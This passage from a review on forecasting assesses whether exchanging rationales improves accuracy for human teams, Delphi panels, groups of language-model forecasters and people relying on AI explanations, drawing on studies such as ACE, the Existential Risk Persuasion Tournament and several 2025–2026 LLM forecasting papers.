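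Teams gave their members much more than other people's reasons. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe members sharing news articles, arguing about the evidence and exchanging rationales. Good Judgment also trained teams to hold one another to high standards of proof and to criticize constructively, and it ranked them against other teams. The comparison with people who saw the crowd's numbers is also imperfect because, in the first season, the team website did not systematically display teammates' forecasts, so team members had no convenient summary of the numbers to go with their discussion.

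People who worked alone could also explain their forecasts, but only the researchers read what they wrote. Teams therefore did better because their members read each other's comments and interacted, or because they wrote more knowing that someone would read it. Members who commented more often were more accurate (*r* = .19 in the first season and .22 in the second), although keen members would probably comment more and forecast better even if commenting did not help.

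Some researchers doubt that teams improved anyone's judgment. Forecasters in ACE chose which questions to answer and when, and waiting tends to make forecasts more accurate. In the table, people who worked alone improved by 0.12 between the first week and the last, which is more than the teams' lead over them in any period. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalyzed the first two seasons with a statistical model that tries to separate forecasters' underlying ability from the effects of these choices. Once they controlled for those effects, the benefits of teams and training shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

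In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replied that good forecasters need to be skilled at choosing questions and choosing when to forecast. The original analysis had also controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates, and teams still had a clear advantage. Comparing forecasts made in the same week, as the table does, also removes much of the benefit of waiting, but it doesn't adjust for which questions people chose. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. If teammates alert one another to news, their forecasts improve, and a model that removes the effect of timing removes some of the team's contribution. But someone who needs a forecast by a fixed date doesn't benefit from a forecaster's skill at knowing when to wait.

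Mellers proposed settling the dispute with a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period. That would show whether teams help when nobody can choose easy questions or wait for news, but not whether any benefit comes from the reasons.

### Joining an elite team

After the first season, Good Judgment put the best 2% of forecasters in teams of superforecasters, who then did far better than everyone else. They may have improved by working in teams, or they may just have been good forecasters already.

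Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, used a regression discontinuity design to estimate how an invitation to an elite team affected accuracy, studying 982 forecasters from the second and third seasons. Good Judgment had invited people to the elite teams if their first-season score passed a cutoff. Forecasters who just passed and those who just missed were practically equal in skill, so a jump in the next season's accuracy at the cutoff can be attributed to the invitation. They estimated the jump at 0.265 standard deviations of the scores on a typical question, with a standard error of 0.035. The estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

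That is a substantial effect, and it is not due to selecting talented people. But those who passed the cutoff got a flattering title and some of the tournament's best forecasters as teammates, while those who just missed it stayed in ordinary teams or kept working alone. Superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question in the second season, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that extra information and better analysis may not be distinguishable in this setting.

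Horowitz and colleagues then compared what the teams wrote. Members of elite teams wrote longer first comments and returned to the discussion more often. Comments were also spread more evenly among them. The most active member of an elite team typically wrote three to six times as many comments on a question as the average member. In other teams, the most active member wrote at least eight times as many on about half of the questions. Teams in which a larger share of members commented were more accurate, even after controlling for training and elite status, but the benefit leveled off once about 40% of members took part.

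They studied the content with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and set it to find 45 topics. One topic consisted of references to teammates, such as following someone's lead or thanking them for a link. Two others concerned analysis. In a typical comment on probabilistic reasoning, a forecaster used past volatility to estimate a 14% chance that a market price would reach 105, noted that option prices implied about 10%, and asked teammates to criticize the calculation.

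Among elite forecasters, first comments that combined analysis with references to teammates were associated with more accurate final forecasts, but neither feature was by itself. This is fairly weak evidence that people benefit from engaging with one another's arguments. The pattern appeared only in elite teams, the result for probabilistic reasoning did not reach the usual 5% significance level, and there are many combinations to examine in a model with 45 topics. Forecasters who read and answer their teammates' comments are probably also more diligent in other ways, which could explain their accuracy.

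The comment about the market price also shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of reasons in a team. A teammate who reads it learns a probability, a method for checking that probability, and the level of option prices. If her forecast then improves, nobody can tell which of the three helped.

### Separate debates among small groups

Teams in ACE worked together for months. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested much shorter discussions with a live audience of 5,180 people. Participants first estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower on their own. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, agreed on an answer to each, and finally revised their individual estimates. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average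 of the original estimates. Even the average of four groups' answers, which came from twenty people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of independent estimates.

Averaging thousands of estimates cancels almost all random error, so the discussions must have either reduced errors that many people shared or led the groups to discard wild guesses that would have distorted the average.

It also mattered that the groups did not talk to one another. Suppose 100 people make estimates that all lean 10% too high, and each estimate also has a random error with a standard deviation of 20%. The squared error of their average is then about 10² + 20²/100 = 104. Now suppose that discussion halves the lean but leaves everyone in the discussion with the same answer, whose random error has a standard deviation of 15%. Averaging the answers of twenty separate groups of five would reduce the squared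 error to about 5² + 15²/20 = 36. A single discussion among all 100 would raise it to 5² + 15² = 250, because everyone would share one random error and averaging could not reduce it. An organizer who splits the crowd into small groups and averages their answers can therefore get much of the benefit of discussion without making everyone's errors the same.

The experiment compared discussion with no discussion, so it didn't separate the effect of sharing reasons from the effect of sharing estimates. People in a group heard four other estimates and any arguments for them, and they had to agree on an answer. Groups that could exchange only numbers might have achieved some of the same improvement. The questions were also about facts that someone in the group might half remember. Forecasters can't remember the result of next year's election, although one of them may know of a relevant poll.

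### Reading reasons without joining a team

The Delphi method makes it easier to separate the effect of sharing reasons from the other effects of teamwork. Panel members never meet. They give their estimates privately, receive an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and then revise, often over several rounds. An experimenter can therefore give one panel only a summary of the numbers and another panel the reasons as well, with no difference in leadership, friendship or shared reading.

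Best (1974), in *An Experiment in Delphi Estimation in Marketing Decision Making*, gave one set of panels the median and range of the estimates, and gave another set the members' reasons as well. The panels with reasons were significantly more accurate on one of the two questions. Of the designs discussed here, this one comes closest to testing whether reasons add anything to numbers, but two questions are far too few to rely on.

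Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, compared panel members who received statistical summaries, reasons without averages, or no feedback before answering again. Accuracy improved most with reasons. People who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be toward the right answer, while the others' changes did not tend to improve accuracy. It seems that people move toward a group's average whether or not the group is right, but change their forecasts in response to a reason only if they find it convincing.

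The accountability experiment in ACE produced similar evidence on a larger scale. The raters could revise their own forecasts after reading a rationale. They saw only the text, so they could not copy the writer's probability unless the text revealed it.

| Who wrote the rationale | Readings followed by a revision |
|---|---|
| Forecasters who answered for process | 10.6% |
| Hybrid group | 9.9% |
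| Forecasters who answered for accuracy | 8.2% |

About 85% of the revisions made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per revision was about the same, whichever group had written the rationale. In a thousand readings, rationales from the process group would therefore lead to about 90 improved forecasts, and rationales from the accuracy group to about 70. Rewarding people for their explanations did not improve their own forecasts, but it made the explanations somewhat more useful to readers. This is the strongest evidence from ACE that requiring explanations could benefit people other than the writer.

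The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiment had no comparison group that revisited a question without reading anything. If most of the events did not happen, a reader who lowered her forecast for any reason would usually improve it. Some readers may also have entered a change they already had in mind. The comparison between the groups of writers is sounder, since Good Judgment assigned the writers randomly and the same pool of readers saw their work. But it compares two kinds of rationale, so it does not show how much a reader gains from a rationale over a bare probability.

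The Forecasting Research Institute's Team Dynamics experiment is large enough to measure the effect of deliberation much more precisely. Its 3,143 participants first made the solo forecasts already described, then read other people's rationales and forecast again. Because everyone answered the same questions before and after, the experiment avoids much of the dispute about ACE. In June 2026, Karvetski described a paper with the full results as forthcoming, and only the pre-registration was public. The analysis published by then covers only the accuracy of the solo forecasts, so it does not show whether reading the rationales improved the second forecasts. To attribute an improvement to the reasons, the researchers would also need a comparable group that saw only other people's numbers.

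### Months of argument about existential risk

Most of these experiments involved short comments on questions that would soon be answered. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how much people change their forecasts on questions whose answers may be decades away when they have months to argue and a financial reason to convince each other. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, including superforecasters and specialists in threats such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write rationales that would make others' forecasts more accurate.

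The specialists began more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and remained so. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In an earlier account, *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) reports that the two sides wrote millions of words and made thousands of forecasts but converged minimally.

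By Aumann's agreement theorem, honest, rational people with the same prior would not have ended up disagreeing like this. The participants may have started with different priors, for instance about how often a new technology turns out as its critics fear, and exchanging evidence need not remove such a difference quickly. Karger and colleagues suggest instead that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

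No group in the tournament exchanged only numbers, so we cannot tell what the rationales contributed. The lack of movement also does not show that the arguments were bad. If one side was nearly right at the start, ideally only the other side would have moved, and we cannot tell from the forecasts about the distant future which side was nearly right.

The nearer questions give a partial check. By the middle of 2025, 38 of them had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so more. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the results that language models actually achieved on three tests, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the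 largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On these three questions, the superforecasters would have done better if they had moved toward the specialists, but in 2022 they had no easy way to know that. The two groups turned out equally accurate over all 38 questions, so always deferring to the specialists would not have been an obvious improvement. The superforecasters would have had to recognize from the rationales that the specialists' case was stronger on AI than on other subjects, and they apparently did not do so in four months of reading them.

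## AI forecasters that read each other's reasons

Using language models as forecasters gives researchers more control when they study what forecasters gain from reading one another's reasons. Researchers can decide exactly what each model reads and ask the same question again without the model remembering its first answer. They also don't have to worry that forecasters picked easy questions or worked harder because they were on a good team. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

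### Three models and 202 questions

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The groups were either diverse, with one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, or identical, with three copies of one of these models. For each question, Gemini also summarized Metaculus comments into three separate pieces of information. Either every model in a group read all three pieces (shared information) or each read a different one (divided information).

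1. Each model wrote a rationale and gave a probability on its own.
2. Each model read the other two models' rationales and probabilities. The prompt asked whether they raised anything it had missed and whether their reasoning was convincing, and told it not to feel obliged to change its forecast.
3. Each model wrote a new rationale and gave a new probability.

The group's forecast, before and after the exchange, was the median of the three probabilities. Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 80% to 99% increases the Brier score from 0.64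 to 0.98, but the log loss from 1.61 to 4.61.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Diverse | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Identical | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Identical | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Diverse groups with shared information improved by about 4%, which is like raising the probability they typically gave to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Diverse groups with divided information also improved by about 4%, but the change varied so much between questions that it could easily be chance. Brier scores showed the same pattern.

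This evidence is modest because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for their number, and a standard adjustment would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. The evidence for a difference between diverse and identical groups with shared information is a little stronger. Their changes differ by 0.040, about 2.5 times the standard error if the two changes are independent. But nearly all of the worsening in identical groups came from trios of Gemini, whose log loss rose by 0.052, while trios of GPT-5 or Claude hardly changed. It is safer to conclude that copies of the same model gained nothing from the exchange than that it harmed them.

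Using different models in a group may have helped at least as much as letting the models read each other's reasons. Before any exchange, groups of different models were ahead of groups of identical models by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with divided information.

### Was it the reasons or the numbers?

Schneider and Schramm expected models to benefit by pooling what they knew, so groups with divided information should have gained the most. They did not, but the extra information may not have been useful enough to be worth pooling. For a question about whether new US claims for unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a week in June, one of the three pieces of information reported that claims had recently reached 247,000, which is very useful, but another mostly listed the states where claims had risen or fallen. Compared with no information, having all three pieces improved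 individual first-round forecasts by 0.038 in the diverse condition, with a standard error of 0.039, and made practically no difference in the identical condition. The uncertainty is large enough that the information could have helped a good deal without the test detecting it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models failed to pool useful facts or had few useful facts to pool.

The study also can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of numbers, because the models always saw both. Suppose three models forecast 50%, 80% and 90%, and each moves halfway toward their average of 73% without reading the rationales. Their forecasts become 62%, 77% and 82%, and the median falls from 80% to 77%. Three copies of one model that forecast 79%, 80% and 81% would barely move. If moving toward the average tends to improve accuracy, exchanging numbers alone would help diverse groups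 but not identical ones, which is the pattern the study found. The identical groups also made a second attempt and didn't improve, so a second attempt is not enough by itself. Adding a group that exchanged only probabilities would have separated the two effects. Schneider and Schramm have published their data, so anyone could at least check whether the plain mean of the first-round forecasts does as well as the median after the exchange.

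*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did include a numbers-only condition. Li and colleagues gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini 250 resolved questions from Polymarket, with up to 20 documents for each question. In the main design, all three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also read a private share of the rest. The copies made forecasts, exchanged arguments that cited documents, and forecast again without ever seeing each other's probabilities. Li and colleagues also tested some of the arrangements on 231 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. The table gives the Brier score of the mean forecast.

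| Documents | What the copies exchanged | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly private | Nothing | 0.1698 | |
| Partly private | Probabilities | 0.1687 | |
| Partly private | Arguments | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| All the same | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| All the same | Arguments | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |

When copies had private documents, exchanging arguments did slightly better than exchanging probabilities, which did slightly better than exchanging nothing, but none of these differences is statistically significant. In the argument condition, every copy also received the full text of any document that another copy had cited, so the comparison tests reasons and evidence together against probabilities alone.

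One of their examples shows how exchanging arguments can correct a mistake that exchanging probabilities would not. The question, which opened after Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Alaska in August 2025, was whether they would meet by November 30. Two copies gave 97% because they treated reports of the August meeting as settling the question. The third gave 3%, since that meeting was over and nobody had scheduled another. After the exchange of arguments, the copies gave 7%, 8% and 4%, and no further meeting took place. If they had exchanged only probabilities, the third copy would have learned that it was in the minority, and the other two would have had no way to find their mistake. Arguments cannot supply a missing fact, though. When the copies forecast whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would be traded before a deadline, no document mentioned a possible trade.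 The exchange lowered their forecasts from 18%, 18% and 27% to between 12% and 14%, but he was traded.

Li and colleagues conclude that private evidence makes deliberation work. When all the copies read the same documents and saw each other's probabilities, their disagreement fell by about three quarters after one exchange, and their forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast at the base rate, which would score 0.1782 on the Polymarket questions. Hiding the probabilities but keeping the same documents removed nearly all the harm on the Polymarket questions (0.1649) and almost none on FutureX. So the harm seems to have come from copies following each other's probabilities on Polymarket, and from their reading the same evidence on FutureX.

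*FutureSim* (2026) reports that copies of DeepSeek v3.2 that could see a crowd forecast did slightly better than copies working alone. However, they were already ahead before they saw it, possibly because their instructions mentioned competitors, so their lead doesn't by itself show that exchanging numbers helped.

### Models that reconcile other models' forecasts

A developer can have another model, a supervisor, read all the forecasters' reports and choose a probability, instead of letting the forecasters read each other's reports. The supervisor acts as the aggregator who compares clues, and the obvious test is whether it is more accurate than a plain average of the same forecasts.

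Alur, Stadie and colleagues ran this test at the investment firm Bridgewater (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). Ten agents searched the news separately, and each wrote a forecast with its reasoning. The table compares ways to combine the ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A supervisor reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
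| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A supervisor also searches for facts that would settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean, pushed away from 50% | 0.1076 |

A forecast chosen at random scored about 0.119, so asking a model to pick the best one barely helped. The supervisor that only read the reports did better than the model picking one forecast, but worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues found that it gave too much weight to outliers. In a mean of ten forecasts, an unusual one gets a tenth of the weight however well it is argued. If nine agents say 20% and one says 80%, the mean is 26%, but a supervisor impressed by the one dissenting argument might well say 40%.

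The supervisor that could search beat the mean by 0.0015. It listed the points the agents disagreed on, such as the right base rate, and then looked them up. It replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in its new forecast. Its advantage over the supervisor that only read the reports could therefore come from the new facts, from using the mean when in doubt, or from both. The agents' reasons may still have helped by showing what to check. To test that, Alur and colleagues would have had to compare this supervisor with one that searched just as much without seeing the reports.

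Pushing the mean away from 50% improved the score by 0.0064, over four times as much as the searching supervisor did, and required no text. The formula multiplies the log odds by 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. The complete system, including the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so it is doubtful that the supervisor added anything once the mean was corrected. The correction does not suit every model. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, but in experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini was overconfident about Yes, and pulling its forecasts toward 30% improved them.

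Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, also tried such a supervisor, giving it the reasoning from several runs without their probabilities and letting it search. In preliminary tests on ForecastBench, it did worse than the simple mean, though Murphy gives no figures. Li and colleagues had a supervisor reconcile the forecasts of ten copies and got 0.1897 on their Polymarket questions, better than the 0.1992 from the median of five other copies. Because the two methods used different forecasts, that result does not show whether the supervisor improved on averaging.

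So far, a developer with ten forecasts has little reason to pay for an eleventh model just to read them. She would do better to take the mean, correct it using past results, and use a supervisor, if at all, to find facts the agents disagree about.

### Copies share most of their errors

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate how many independent forecasters a group of models is worth. They use the overlap model's formula, but replace the share of information in common with the correlation between models' errors. For copies of the same model, the correlation averaged 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1.5. Between models from different families, it averaged 0.40, which makes ten models worth 2.2 independent forecasters. These were small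 models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to forecasting.

Models from different companies also tend to make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three different models judged how prediction markets should resolve. Combining their judgments raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point. If their errors had been independent, the gain would have been about 9 points.

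Forecasting shows the same problem. The forecasting company Mantic tested every combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 questions from the same Metaculus tournament that Schneider and Schramm used. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), the best combination had two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so its advantage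 is probably somewhat smaller on new ones.

An aggregator can use such differences without reading any reasons. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from pairs of weaker models, using weights learned from past forecasts. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest single model. Each comparison included about 70 pairs, so some of these successes may be due to luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

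Using different models helps little if they all rely on the same source. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four different models favored the same result in 92% of matches. Their probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, so they were mostly repeating its price. Giving agents different research to do can reduce this overlap. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that splits each question into several angles, sends an agent to investigate each one, and merges their reports.

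These results support the overlap model's claim that forecasters who share most of their information add little to one another. They also show that copies of a language model share habits of interpretation as well as clues, which rationales cannot easily fix. If three copies misread a report in the same way, their rationales will all contain the same bad argument. A careful aggregator would count it once and avoid becoming too confident, but she would still have the wrong answer unless she noticed the mistake.

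The overlap model also predicts that copies should benefit from exchanging reasons when they hold different evidence, even though they interpret it alike. Schneider and Schramm found no such benefit, but the information in their study may have been of little use. Li and colleagues found a small benefit that could be due to chance. No one has established how much the errors differed in the diverse groups that did improve. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that Schneider and Schramm did not measure this directly, and recommends that researchers report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the 0.004 between arguments and probabilities in the Polymarket data would probably take a few thousand questions.

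## Do an AI's reasons help people judge it, or only persuade them?

Someone reading an AI forecast with its rationale has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose that without the rationale she would accept 60% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The 10-point gap measures her discrimination, which is how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. A rationale that changes the figures to 75% and 40% helps her judge the AI, because it widens the gap to 35 points. If the figures change to 75% and 65% instead, the rationale has only persuaded her, since it raises her reliance on the AI but leaves the gap at 10 points.

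Whether persuasion hurts her depends on how good the AI is. If a share *a* of its answers are right, and she accepts a share *R* of the right answers and *W* of the wrong ones, the share of her verdicts that are correct is

*aR* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*).

| Share of the AI's answers that are right | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 47% | 64.5% |
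| 50% | 55% | 55% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 58% | 67% | 72% |

The best AI systems forecast better than most people, so many users would probably gain from anything that made them defer to AI more. But a user who knew from an AI's track record that it was right 80% of the time could do better by accepting every answer than she would with either explanation. Without a track record, a persuasive explanation makes her trust a bad forecaster as readily as a good one.

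### Forecasting with an AI's help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on people who forecast with AI assistants. In November 2023, 991 people, who could each consult a chatbot, answered six questions about quantities at the end of December, such as the closing value of a stock index and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident, which the researchers called the noisy assistant. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts.

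The table gives each group's average error, in units of the spread of the control group's errors on each question.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Noisy assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Both GPT-4 groups were clearly more accurate than the controls, but the experiment detected no difference between users of the good assistant and users of the deliberately bad one (*p* = .39). One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly influenced this result. Without that question, the good assistant's users were significantly more accurate than the bad assistant's users, but the researchers ran that analysis only after seeing the data.

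When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the noisy one overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the good one by 20%. People evidently did not just copy the noisy assistant's figure, since their error on that question (0.68) was close to that of the controls (0.71). Users of the good assistant had an error of 0.34. So people may have had some ability to disregard absurd advice, although the researchers also capped extreme errors, which made the worst mistakes count for less.

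The experiment cannot show how much the assistants' reasons contributed. Both GPT-4 assistants gave numbers, reasons and answers to whatever else people asked, while the control group got a weaker model that gave no numbers, so the whole improvement could have come from the numbers.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, describes a small pilot with live yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The 77 people she analyzed worked in teams of three, and some teams had a language model to consult. People without one had an average Brier score of 0.147, and the models alone averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the people who had a model into three types according to how they used it:

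- 24 people mostly adopted the model's answer (0.104);
- nine used it to check a guess they had already made (0.317);
- nine reasoned back and forth with it (0.038).

Together, these figures give an average of about 0.136, so access to a model barely helped people overall, and they still did far worse than the models. The people who used the model to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming believes they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. That is plausible, but she classified people after the fact, the groups are tiny, and the nine best may have been better forecasters to begin with. She also did not vary whether people saw the models' reasons.

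### When an AI argues for the wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an AI's arguments on forecasting questions. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers won bonuses.

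About a third of the questions were forecasts for two weeks ahead, such as whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise. Nobody knew the answers yet, so Liu and colleagues counted the answer that fitted the recent trend as correct when they measured how often people followed the advice. The trend-based answer turned out to be right for 14 of the 18 forecasting questions.

People followed Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Those who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Claude's arguments raised this to 82% when they supported the right answer and lowered it to 55% when they supported the wrong one.

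People were much worse at resisting bad advice about the future. On questions of fact, they followed Claude 94% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 40% when it argued for the wrong one. If a third of the questions were forecasts, the overall figures imply that people followed Claude on forecasts roughly 78% of the time when it argued for the expected answer and 57% when it argued against it. The gap between following good and bad advice was therefore 54 points on questions of fact but only about 21 on forecasts.

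Even the 21-point gap may have nothing to do with the quality of the arguments. The gap would be the same if people without Claude's arguments would have picked the expected answer about 60% of the time, and Claude swayed them equally in both directions. On questions of fact, many quiz takers already knew that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*, so an argument for another painting didn't persuade them.

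This experiment is the most direct evidence that AI arguments can make people accept bad forecasts, but it tested a model told to win a live debate, whereas an AI forecaster normally argues for the probability it has given. The experiment also had no group that saw Claude's answer without its arguments, so some people may have followed the answer alone.

### Explanations of uncertain predictions

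*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did include a group that saw only the AI's answer. The 320 participants used a short table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. In the other groups, the prediction came with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

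The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (*p* = .44). They did affect how often people followed the AI, but not in the way the researchers had predicted. People relied on the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was less certain with mildly persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Neutral explanations, the kind an AI forecaster is most likely to give, therefore increased reliance at least as much as persuasive ones.

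A further, unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which fits the accuracy result. If an explanation made people 5 points more likely to follow both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would rise by only 2 points with an AI that is right 70% of the time. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small change, so it does not rule out a small benefit from persuasion. It does make a large improvement in people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones unlikely, because that would have raised accuracy more visibly.

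These tasks resemble forecasting more than those in most experiments on explanations do. A student's study time and absences make passing more or less likely but don't determine the result, so an explanation that weighs them sensibly can still support the wrong prediction.

### Arguing one side or both

An explanation that gives only reasons for the AI's answer doesn't help the reader find its weaknesses. A two-sided explanation, which also gives reasons against the answer, might help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

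Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided explanation. A different model wrote both kinds of explanation after DeepSeek R1 had answered.

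| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was as large with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, and 60.4% of verdicts were correct in both groups. With the summary, people also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues write that this happened only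 with the two-sided explanation. Even the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4.

Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation made people about 7 points less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied on the AI less but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would help someone for whom accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the AI is usually right, the trace would be more useful.

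The groups were also too small for a firm ranking. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% has a standard error of about 7 points, even if the verdicts were all independent. The 15-point increase in the gap with a trace or a two-sided explanation has a standard error of about 10. Pooling the four kinds of explanation gives an average gap of 18 points, which is 12 more than with the answer alone, and that difference has a standard error of about 8. The results suggest that explanations in general helped somewhat, but the difference could also be due to chance.

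People who said they could not solve a problem were most like someone reading a forecast. When they saw only the answer, 47% of their verdicts were correct, slightly worse than guessing. This rose to 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with a two-sided explanation or a summary, and 59% with the trace. Two-sided explanations had a clearer lead only among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. These subgroups are even smaller, so the order could easily change in another experiment.

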